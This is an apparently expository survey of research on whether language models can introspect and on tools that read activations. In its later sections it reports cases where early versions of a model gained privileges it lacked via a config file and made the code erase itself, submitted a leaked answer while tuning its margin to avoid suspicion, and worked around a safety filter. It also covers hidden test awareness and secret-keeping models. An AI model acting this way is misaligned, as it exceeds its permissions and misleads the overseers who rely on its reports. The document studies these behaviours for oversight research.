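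In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave language models a test like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. They asked a model to suppose it had been given a prompt, such as a number sequence to continue, and to predict a property of its answer, such as whether it would be odd or even. They then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They asked for a property because, if asked for the answer itself, the model could ignore the word "suppose" and just continue the sequence.

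Without training, the models did no better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers trained a second model, as an outside observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. The researchers also changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no new examples of self-prediction, and the model's predictions still matched its new behaviour.

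Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no introspective advantage in 21 open models that they hadn't trained to predict themselves. They compared two measures of what a model knows about grammar. The first is the probability the model gives to each of two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", which researchers can read directly. The second is the model's answer when asked which sentence is better English.

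If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's, even when the two models are nearly identical. Some of the models tested differed only in the random numbers their training started from. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better the more similar the two models were, but the model had no additional advantage in matching its own.

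Neither study found self-knowledge in untrained models, but the studies differ over how to interpret the advantage that appeared after training. Song and colleagues point out that Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o does simply because it is more like Llama. Similarly, a woman's sister may predict her choices better than a stranger who has studied them, without having direct access to her thoughts.

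Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out internally what it would answer, then report whether that answer is odd or even. This would fit both results, because the model would beat an observer that works differently, but a near-twin could do almost as well by working out its own answer. It would also explain why the trained models failed on questions about long outputs such as stories, which they can't work out in advance in a single step. In Lindsey's similar reading, models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing.

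One weakness of the grammar study is that its questions are about English, so a model can answer them correctly from what it knows about English without consulting its own probabilities. The result shows that these answers are poor evidence of the probabilities, but not that a model couldn't learn to report the probabilities if asked about them. A fairer test would train a model to predict itself and train a nearly identical model to predict it too. Binder and colleagues instead deliberately chose observers that behaved differently from the model being predicted.

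Even after training, GPT-4o was wrong about half the time when predicting its own answers. When possible, giving the model the actual prompt is better than asking what it would answer.

### Eight models that couldn't tell

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Emilio Ferrara altered language models' activations while they worked on ordinary test questions, on subjects such as arithmetic and programming. He asked the models whether anything had changed, how sure they were, where the change was and what kind it was. He made over 78,000 measurements. The eight models whose reports were no better than guessing had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters.

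The experiment used three comparisons. In sham runs, the model got the same questions with nothing altered. In other runs, a random disturbance replaced the chosen one, to test whether the model noticed a particular change or only general disruption. Finally, an unaltered copy of the model read only the visible text, to show how much any reader could infer from it.

*D-prime* (d′) measures how well yes-or-no answers separate real trials from shams. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of real trials answered yes, the false-alarm rate is the share of shams answered yes, and z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If a model says yes on 84% of real trials and 50% of shams, d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. If it says yes on 84% of both, d′ is 0, even though the hit rate is the same.

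*AUROC* serves the same purpose for graded answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model rates its certainty that something changed as 8 and 6 on two real trials, and as 7 and 3 on two shams. The real trial scores higher in three of the four possible real-sham pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

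Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the two models that Ferrara tested most heavily, distinguished real trials from sham ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs. The test of all eight models had only 508 pairs, but performance was also at chance, with a d′ of 0.00 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.04. A further test on three of the models, which varied the layer and component that Ferrara altered, had the same result.

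With over 11,000 pairs, an effect too small to be useful can still be statistically significant. Ferrara therefore calculated the largest advantage the data allowed, which was below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. The direction of the effect is also doubtful. He had left out pairs with unreadable answers, and when he counted those answers as no evidence of a change, the result fell below chance.

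In the test of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B answered no on every real and sham trial with a readable answer. Mistral answered yes on 95% of the real trials and 90% of the shams. Neither model's answers distinguished real changes from shams, but someone who saw only the real trials might think that Mistral was excellent at detecting changes and that Qwen could not detect them.

The probes showed that the information was there to report. The probe for Qwen got 46 of 48 new activations from the altered layer right, and the one for Mistral got 36. At two later layers, closer to the output, neither probe made any mistakes.

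As a control, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen on 400 altered and 400 unaltered examples. It then answered correctly on all 100 new alterations and all 100 shams, for a d′ of 5.15. So 800 examples were enough to turn a model that always said no into one that reported this kind of change almost perfectly.

The original Qwen's confidence carried some information about the intervention. The model answered no whether or not Ferrara had altered its activations, but its average confidence was 0.86 without the intervention and 0.62 with it. The AUROC for confidence was 0.647, the largest effect among the eight models, and Ferrara didn't correct for selecting the largest of eight results. The drop in confidence may also not be introspection in Lindsey's sense, because a disturbed model might be less confident about everything. Asking it unrelated questions under the same intervention would help to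 settle that.

The study's models were all much smaller than the best current ones, and its interventions were all artificial, so the results may not extend to states that arise in normal use. The controls were also incomplete. Ferrara matched the random disturbance's effect to the real one's in Qwen, but overshot by about 40% in Mistral and matched only the size of the disturbance in the other six models. The text-only observer was the weakest of the three he had planned. These gaps in the controls would matter more if the models had seemed to succeed, because the controls are mainly meant to expose false successes.

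Opus 4.1 may have done better partly because it is more capable. But Lindsey's injections also represented concepts, which most of Ferrara's interventions did not. When Lindsey injected random patterns instead, Opus 4.1 reported noticing them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength.

### How a report becomes grounded

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate answers from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which word they had altered. They scored only the first fragment of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

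| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words. With digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly output "none" only 13% of the time, so its false alarms were far more common than its correct detections. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that it located best. Random patterns of the same size produced results below chance. Small models seem able to report some changes to their activations, provided that the changes represent concepts and the experimenters choose them carefully.

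Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produced the report, focusing on *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with outputs from another run and found two groups. "Gate heads" in the middle layers mainly affect whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it names.

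When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model said "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried information about the location. A model can therefore deny a change while having information about it. Ferrara's probes had already shown that such information could fail to reach the report, and this experiment identifies one place where it can be blocked.

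In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how an accurate report can develop during training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. For Gregor Samsa, for example, the model had to choose between washing machines that differed in features such as price and noise. Each character had five randomly generated preferences, which the model could learn only from the correct choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

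The model learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. Early in training, its choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with those behind its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

During that time, the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the model. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this put them where the model's existing machinery for describing things could use them. To test this, they trained only the earlier layers of a smaller model that couldn't describe its preferences accurately, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

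If a report is grounded, the parts of the model that produce it should overlap with the parts that make the choice. The researchers scored how much each trained component contributed to making the choice and to reporting on it, then compared the two patterns, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to determine whether any particular model's report was grounded. An accurate model with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but doesn't come from the process it describes.

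The reports may also be less about the model itself than they seem. A model that says how much Gregor Samsa cares about noise may have learned a fact about Samsa, and could be using it both to choose for him and to describe him.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, asked models about states that occur in normal use rather than injected ones. At each layer, some models send each fragment of text to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Geiping asked which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. The answer can be checked against the model's records, and in one model a random guess would be right one time in 256.

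After training, several models could answer such questions well above chance. One also learned to report other quantities, such as how uncertain it had been about the next word, but it couldn't learn to report how much of the routing weight the top expert had received. Because training changes the routing, Geiping took the correct answers from the same run of the model in which it was learning to report them. With older answers, the model would have been learning to describe a state it was no longer in.

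A model might still infer which expert was used from the word and its context, without reading the routing. Sometimes two experts are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decide between them, even though the text is the same. The trained model then usually named one of the two but could only guess which had been selected. These near-ties are the closest the study comes to varying a natural state while keeping the text fixed. But when Geiping altered the routing artificially, the reports followed the change more often than chance in most conditions. The trained reports seem to depend partly on the model's internal state, but they may also rely on what is predictable from the text.

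### What asking does to the state

Comte doubted that a mind could be observer and observed at once. A language model uses the same network to produce a state and to report on it, so an experimenter has to consider how asking about the state affects it.

Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' activation pattern for aquariums became stronger as they wrote. It was usually somewhat stronger than normal even when they were told *not* to think about aquariums. Asking a model whether it is thinking about something may therefore help cause it to think about that thing.

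The wording of the question also affects how readily a model reports anything. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection showed signs of recognising the concept. A yes to this question is much weaker evidence than a yes in the main experiment, where the model never gave a false alarm.

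An intervention can also change how the model reads the question, so that it effectively answers a different one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* includes trials in which the intervention stops before the question begins, so the model could detect it only from traces of the earlier change. The models stayed at chance in these trials, though there were only 22 such pairs.

Another remedy is to ask about a state that came before the question. In the usual kind of language model, each position in the text draws only on earlier positions, so a later question can't alter the activations that preceded it. A question about an earlier word therefore meets Geiping's requirement that reporting leave the reported state unchanged. Mill similarly replied to Comte that we can remember a mental act just after it happens. The model has an advantage over a person here because its earlier activations don't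 fade, though it may still fail to retrieve them. The remedy doesn't help with a question about what the model is feeling while it answers.

Asking later creates another problem, because by then the model has usually written something from which it could infer the answer. Lindsey tested whether models rely only on that text by asking Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then forcing it to answer "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called the answer an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say that the answer was intentional, and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer had no such effect.

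The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's report must have depended on an internal state from before it answered. This is good evidence that earlier internal states can affect what a model reports. It also shows that such reports can be wrong, because the model hadn't chosen the word. Johansson's participants also defended photographs they hadn't chosen, but they were looking at the wrong photograph, whereas here the experimenters had inserted a false trace of an intention into the model.

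Training affects both a model's access to its internal states and its willingness to report them. Models that had completed only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened, and none did better than chance. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Versions trained to avoid refusing sometimes detected more injections, but several also gave more false alarms. A developer who trains a model to talk more freely about its states may be improving its access to them, lowering its threshold for saying yes, or both. Counting only correct detections can't distinguish these possibilities, so trials without an injection are as necessary after training as before it.

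Training can also suppress a true report. If developers reward a model for denying that it has internal states, its denials may become as uninformative as those of Putnam's super-Spartans. To test whether the model can detect a particular state, researchers could impose that state and compare its answers with those on sham trials, as Ferrara did. If the answers don't differ, they could train a copy to report the state and test it on new examples. Success would show that the copy can access the information after training, but it wouldn't make the original model's denials any more reliable.

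## How tools that read activations work, and how they fail

Ferrara's probes detected changes that the models couldn't report. But a probe only scores a property that someone chose in advance. Newer tools turn activations into English, which is much easier to use. Readers can easily mistake this text for the model's own account of itself, although a different model generated it.

### Probes and features

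*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses probes for truth. Researchers train these probes on a model's activations at one layer as it processes sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the researchers conclude that the model represents truth at that layer.

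Testing a probe on labeled sentences only checks that it agrees with the labels. In most lists of true and false sentences, the true ones are also the ones that experts believe and that sound reasonable, so a probe could track expert belief or plausibility instead of truth and still pass. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated ones, so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth along two directions, one of which depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. If so, a probe trained only on affirmative statements could not separate the two.

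A failed probe is hard to interpret too. Probes for the state of the board in a model trained on the game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the board by colour or by player. The information was there, but one set of labels matched the model's way of representing it much better.

A probe can also pass its test by detecting which model produced the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained twenty copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to each keep one of five words secret. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from conversations unrelated to it. But the probes were fitted and tested on activations from the same copies, and Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that a probe could have learned to tell the copies apart without detecting anything about the words. Testing the probes on a copy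 not used for fitting would help to settle this.

Friedman and Duede mainly worry that a probe can't distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may prepare a case assuming her client is innocent without believing it. Her assumption guides what she does and has to be fairly consistent, so it would pass many of the tests researchers use for belief. Philosophers usually tell the two apart by changing the situation, because acceptance tends to vary with what is at stake, whereas belief should follow the evidence. A probe probably couldn't reveal this difference unless researchers also varied the stakes and the evidence.

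Researchers train *sparse autoencoders*, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a small number of patterns, called features, taken from a large set. Then a person or another model names each feature by looking at the texts where it is most active. The training doesn't require the features to mean anything to people, and a name that fits those texts may describe something that only correlates with what the feature represents.

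When Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training, it flagged transcripts in which features for deception, distress and similar concepts were unusually active. It then had to throw out groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept, or writing a story in which a character mentioned it.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations along with a question in English, and answers in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by further training copies of the models they wanted to examine. Their questions contain a placeholder for each activation. They scale each activation to the length of the oracle's own activation at that placeholder, then add the two together early in the oracle's computation. The oracle therefore gets the activation's direction but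 not its original length.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the other model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it was given. The researchers can look up the answers to all of these, but an auditor wants to ask about things nobody can look up, such as what a model is hiding, and has to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to those questions.

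Oracles that read a model's activations can sometimes reveal what the model was trained to conceal. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On another task, where models followed secret instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. Simple text-only methods were also strong competitors, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks and lost on the third.

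Critics had suspected that such tools only recover the text the model was reading, which an auditor already has. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them a prompt containing only a name. The oracle had to answer questions about that person, such as what their favourite food was. Oracles for three open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. The answers weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have got some of them from the activations. But in this test, asking the open models directly worked far better, since they answered over 80% of such questions correctly.

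Oracles also guess. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often answered even when their confidence was low. A fluent, specific answer therefore isn't evidence that the oracle found anything.

One might expect an oracle to become better at reading a particular model if researchers train it on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found that it can become much worse at the very thing the auditor is looking for. They trained oracles on their secret-keeping models and asked them to name the hidden word. For models that gave hints freely and had no ordinary conversations mixed into their secret-keeping training, the results were:

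| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in a band of middle layers restored the word's probability more than undoing it anywhere else, so the oracle had apparently learned not to pass the information on. One plausible reason is that every activation it saw in training contained the secret, so the secret never helped it choose between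 answers.

These were artificial secrets in a single small model, and the gaps were smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the word. Still, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it isn't there. Zou and colleagues had found something similar in models that denied an injection while carrying information about where it was.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder in 2026 as a way to train such a tool without labelled answers. As Šekrst and Geld describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, it works like this:

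1. Record an activation *h* at one layer of the model, about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Give *h* to the *verbaliser*, a copy of the model, in the place where it would normally receive a word. The verbaliser writes a description consisting of four or five short fragments.
3. Give the description, without *h*, to the *reconstructor*, a copy of the model that stops at the layer *h* came from. It produces a new activation, *ĥ*.
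4. Adjust both copies so that *ĥ* comes closer to *h*.

The quantity to minimise, called the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the two activations:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

In practice, researchers first scale both activations to the same length, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues explain in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The loss, averaged over the numbers in the activation, is then 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two activations. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

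Researchers usually report the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares the loss with that of a lazy alternative that ignores the description and always guesses the average activation, *h̄*:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the NLA gives an error of 30, the fraction is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.6 to 0.8. The score compares two lists of numbers and doesn't depend on whether any sentence is correct, so these results don't mean that 60% to 80% of what the NLAs wrote was true.

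It doesn't depend on whether the sentence is readable, either. The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, or the verbaliser could just quote the text. To keep the descriptions in ordinary English, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text preceding each activation, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style. So the verbaliser first learned what another model would write about a text, as a stand-in for what the first model might be thinking.

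### What the tools have found

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, contains some of the most striking results. One concerns *unverbalised evaluation awareness*, where a model's activations suggest that it recognises a test but nothing it writes mentions this. In Anthropic's automated audits, another model puts the model through invented scenarios. Anthropic removed the ones that openly mentioned testing, then ran a verbaliser on the activation just before each of the model's replies. (It had previously called this tool an "activation oracle", but it trained it without labelled answers, unlike the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues.)

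Written or internal signs that the model recognised a test appeared in 7.6% of the replies, and in most of those the model hadn't said so. Another 9.4% were too ambiguous to classify. In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser's description of its state included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

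For comparison, Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for coding. Only seven of about 2,700 replies (roughly 0.3%) showed internal signs of test awareness. The size of the gap suggests that the readings track some real difference between the audits and ordinary work. But the audits involved much higher stakes, and Anthropic warns that the tool may give more false alarms in real high-stakes situations. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

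In these cases the model had left something out but hadn't denied recognising a test. A few other findings conflict with a reason the model had given. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview didn't have permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have by inserting the code into a configuration file, and it made the code disable itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that the code disabled itself to keep later file comparisons clean. While the model ran the cleanup, the verbaliser produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection", and features connected with strategic manipulation were active.

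The log already shows that the code removed its own traces, so the readings are needed only as evidence of the motive. The two readings agree, but both come from the same model's activations, and both tools might respond to self-erasing code simply because such code usually appears in discussions of malware. The model itself had called the method "sneaky", which is some evidence against the innocent explanation and doesn't depend on either tool.

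In another case, the readings partly supported the model's account. Anthropic had told it not to look at certain database records, but it wrote too broad a search and saw the answer to its task. It later reasoned that this had been unintentional. No worrying features had been active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic thinks it was probably an accident. The model then submitted the leaked answer and widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The verbaliser's output showed this, but so did the model's reasoning, where it had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

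Different tools can also give results that seem to conflict. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model tried to write the script so that the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, though the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser's descriptions, however, presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed that the model was getting round a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. Someone who had seen only the features might have accused the model of knowingly concealing what it was doing.

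All three cases come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic hasn't seen the cover-up behaviour in the final one.

NLAs have been most useful when researchers could confirm their suggestions in another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages for no obvious reason. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. In an auditing exercise, researchers used a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it did so. An automated auditor with an NLA found the root cause without seeing the training data. According to Šekrst and Geld, auditors with earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders had needed that data to succeed. The auditor's success is good evidence that the descriptions contained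 useful clues, though some of them may still have been false.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

If a friend says that coriander tastes like soap to her, we generally believe her, because people are usually reliable about how things taste to them. Šekrst and Geld point out that a verbaliser has no comparable record of reliability for what it writes about the purpose of an activation, and they argue that a good reconstruction score can't substitute for one.

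Suppose an NLA generates two claims about an activation: that it occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those two words to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction. The description can therefore identify the state without explaining it, which would require being right about what the state does.

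Some evidence suggests that true claims help the score. When Anthropic's researchers deleted individual claims about the text from NLA descriptions, reconstruction got worse by more if the claim was true than if it was false. Among false claims, deleting those close to the topic did more damage than deleting the others. We would expect both results if the score measures closeness to the topic and true claims are usually close to it. Both trends were noisy. The researchers also found that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training, so the pressure towards truth can't be very strong. They tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

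*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the distinction directly on one released NLA. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into activations, then picked the description whose activation was closest to the original. It picked the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent description with a single claim changed, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright", it picked the right one only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this isn't clearly better than guessing.

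Denamganaï counted the NLA's own description as true, and a rival as false if its new content didn't appear in the conversation, so some of the "true" descriptions may have contained errors. But the reconstructor had an advantage that no human reader has, because the test compared its output with the original activation. Rewording a description without changing its meaning did little harm, so the poor result doesn't seem to come from a hidden code in the wording. The rivals differed only on facts that anyone could check in the transcript, and the test might give better or worse results for claims about what the model intends.

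Šekrst and Geld's argument shows that the score can't establish that an explanation is correct, not that explanations are usually wrong. Sometimes the information the reconstructor has to recover includes what a state does. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the NLA description said it intended to end the line with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two activations to the model. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse". The word in the description evidently corresponded to something that affected the rhyme, but the researchers learned this from what the model wrote, not from the reconstruction score.

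### Could a reader of the transcript do as well?

A verbaliser is a complete language model, so if it can tell from an activation that the conversation is about a bank and an anxious customer, it can guess the rest of the scene as any reader would. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve words or word fragments before each activation. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that had read the activations at twelve positions. A short quotation can therefore produce a score in the range reported for Claude, at least in the 8-billion-parameter model they used.

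There is also good evidence that verbalisers do read activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activations, as in "king − man + woman = queen", and had a verbaliser describe the result. The resulting activation didn't come from any text, so the verbaliser couldn't have copied the answer from one. The expected fourth word appeared in 80% to 87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did. When they excluded cases where one of the added words alone might have suggested the answer, the success rate was still 77% to 82%.

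Bazzani and Mossing compared a model's own answers with what an NLA could find in the model's activations. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the date a book passage was written, and an essay writer's native language. Qwen got either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations from reading that text. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions. Its activations apparently contained clues that it didn't use when it answered from the text.

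The NLA did better than the smaller model's report, but a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than either from the text alone. Anyone who uses an NLA to override a model should probably compare it with both the model's report and a capable outside reader, since a good reader working from the transcript uses fewer resources and is easier to check.

The results were worse for a question about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. Another model tried to work this out from NLA descriptions. Its accuracy stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the method helped much. They also cite work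 in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

NLAs did better at catching invented facts. Qwen had to look up records with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it reliably made up an answer without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions contained phrases like "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts wrongly suggested that an answer was made up. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

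Their improved NLA reads many layers instead of one, and also gets a summary of earlier activations. The extra layers matter because some information is easier to find at other depths. For six of the secret-keeping models they tested, an ordinary NLA revealed the secret word more often from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. They also added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and checkable claims became substantially more accurate.

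Applying this penalty throughout training mostly made the descriptions vaguer. One source text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed it at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one penalised throughout wrote "likely university setting", which is safer but less useful. In either case, the judge was told to ignore claims it couldn't check, such as those about the model's inner state. The improved NLA may be more accurate about these too, but it wasn't trained to be.

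After the first fifth of training, the NLAs got worse at revealing how Qwen solved maths problems and when a book was written, even though their reconstructions kept improving. So an auditor who picked the NLA with the best reconstruction score could end up with a worse tool.

### Changing the state to test the explanation

Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with a test that an explanation can fail. The test comes from the same Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their map of its computation suggested that it first represented Texas and then used that to reach Austin. If so, replacing the Texas pattern with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did.

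"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how Texas figures in the answer, and it need not get a higher reconstruction score. The intervention does provide evidence about Texas's role, because replacing the Texas pattern should not have produced Sacramento if the pattern had played no part in the answer.

The intervention relied on a map of a *replacement model*, which researchers trained to imitate the original using parts that are easier to interpret. Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so the replacement could match the original in every test and still work differently inside. The Texas pattern came from the replacement, but this is less serious because the researchers added the pattern to the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". If the map were badly wrong, the original would tend not to behave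 as the map predicted. Making such maps also takes a lot of human work for each prompt, which is the main reason people want a tool that takes less.

A successful intervention can still be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's researchers edited an NLA description to say that even numbers are "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and the model's behavior changed when they changed its activations to match. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change could have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the edited state affects the model's choice, but that state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

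The same goes for test awareness. Anthropic made prompts more realistic and pushed activations towards or away from awareness, and the NLA readings moved as expected. In a related experiment on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, suppressing patterns linked to awareness of tests and monitoring modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful requests. So something in the model distinguishes tests from real use and has some influence on behaviour. But a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would presumably respond in much the same way as a belief that the model is being tested.

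Interventions can also show that a sensible name for a state is a poor guide to its effects. In a session where Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Strengthening the feature made the model more likely to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model then tried to do the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad, so an auditor can't tell from a high reading whether the model is more likely to take the action or refuse.

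Šekrst and Geld suggest using the reconstructor to reduce the work these tests take. An auditor could edit one claim in a description, as in the "rabbit" experiment, and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it stays the same, the score gave that claim no support, and she should mark the claim as untested. If it changes, she can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want NLAs to report what identifies a state separately from what supposedly explains it, along with the error rate on claims that people can check. That rate would be a minimum estimate of the error rate on the other claims, since errors about the model's processing are harder to catch.

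This is sensible, but it works best for ordinary behaviour, which can be checked in other ways. Researchers know the right answer about a hidden goal only when they have planted it themselves, and a tool that finds planted goals may miss those that arise in some other way. Training a model against a tool's readings can also make the tool unreliable. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that features had revealed in Mythos Preview, but never used the feature readings directly as a training signal.

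For such questions, Friedman and Duede would look first at behaviour, and also use tools that examine a model's internals. To test whether a model believes something or only goes along with it, they would put the model in many situations, vary the evidence and the stakes, and see what it does.

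## What a model said it believed, and what experiments on its behaviour showed

Anthropic did something close to this when it investigated the incidents it had disclosed in July 2026. One model had repeatedly said what it believed, and Anthropic checked those statements by changing the evidence the model was shown and observing what it did.

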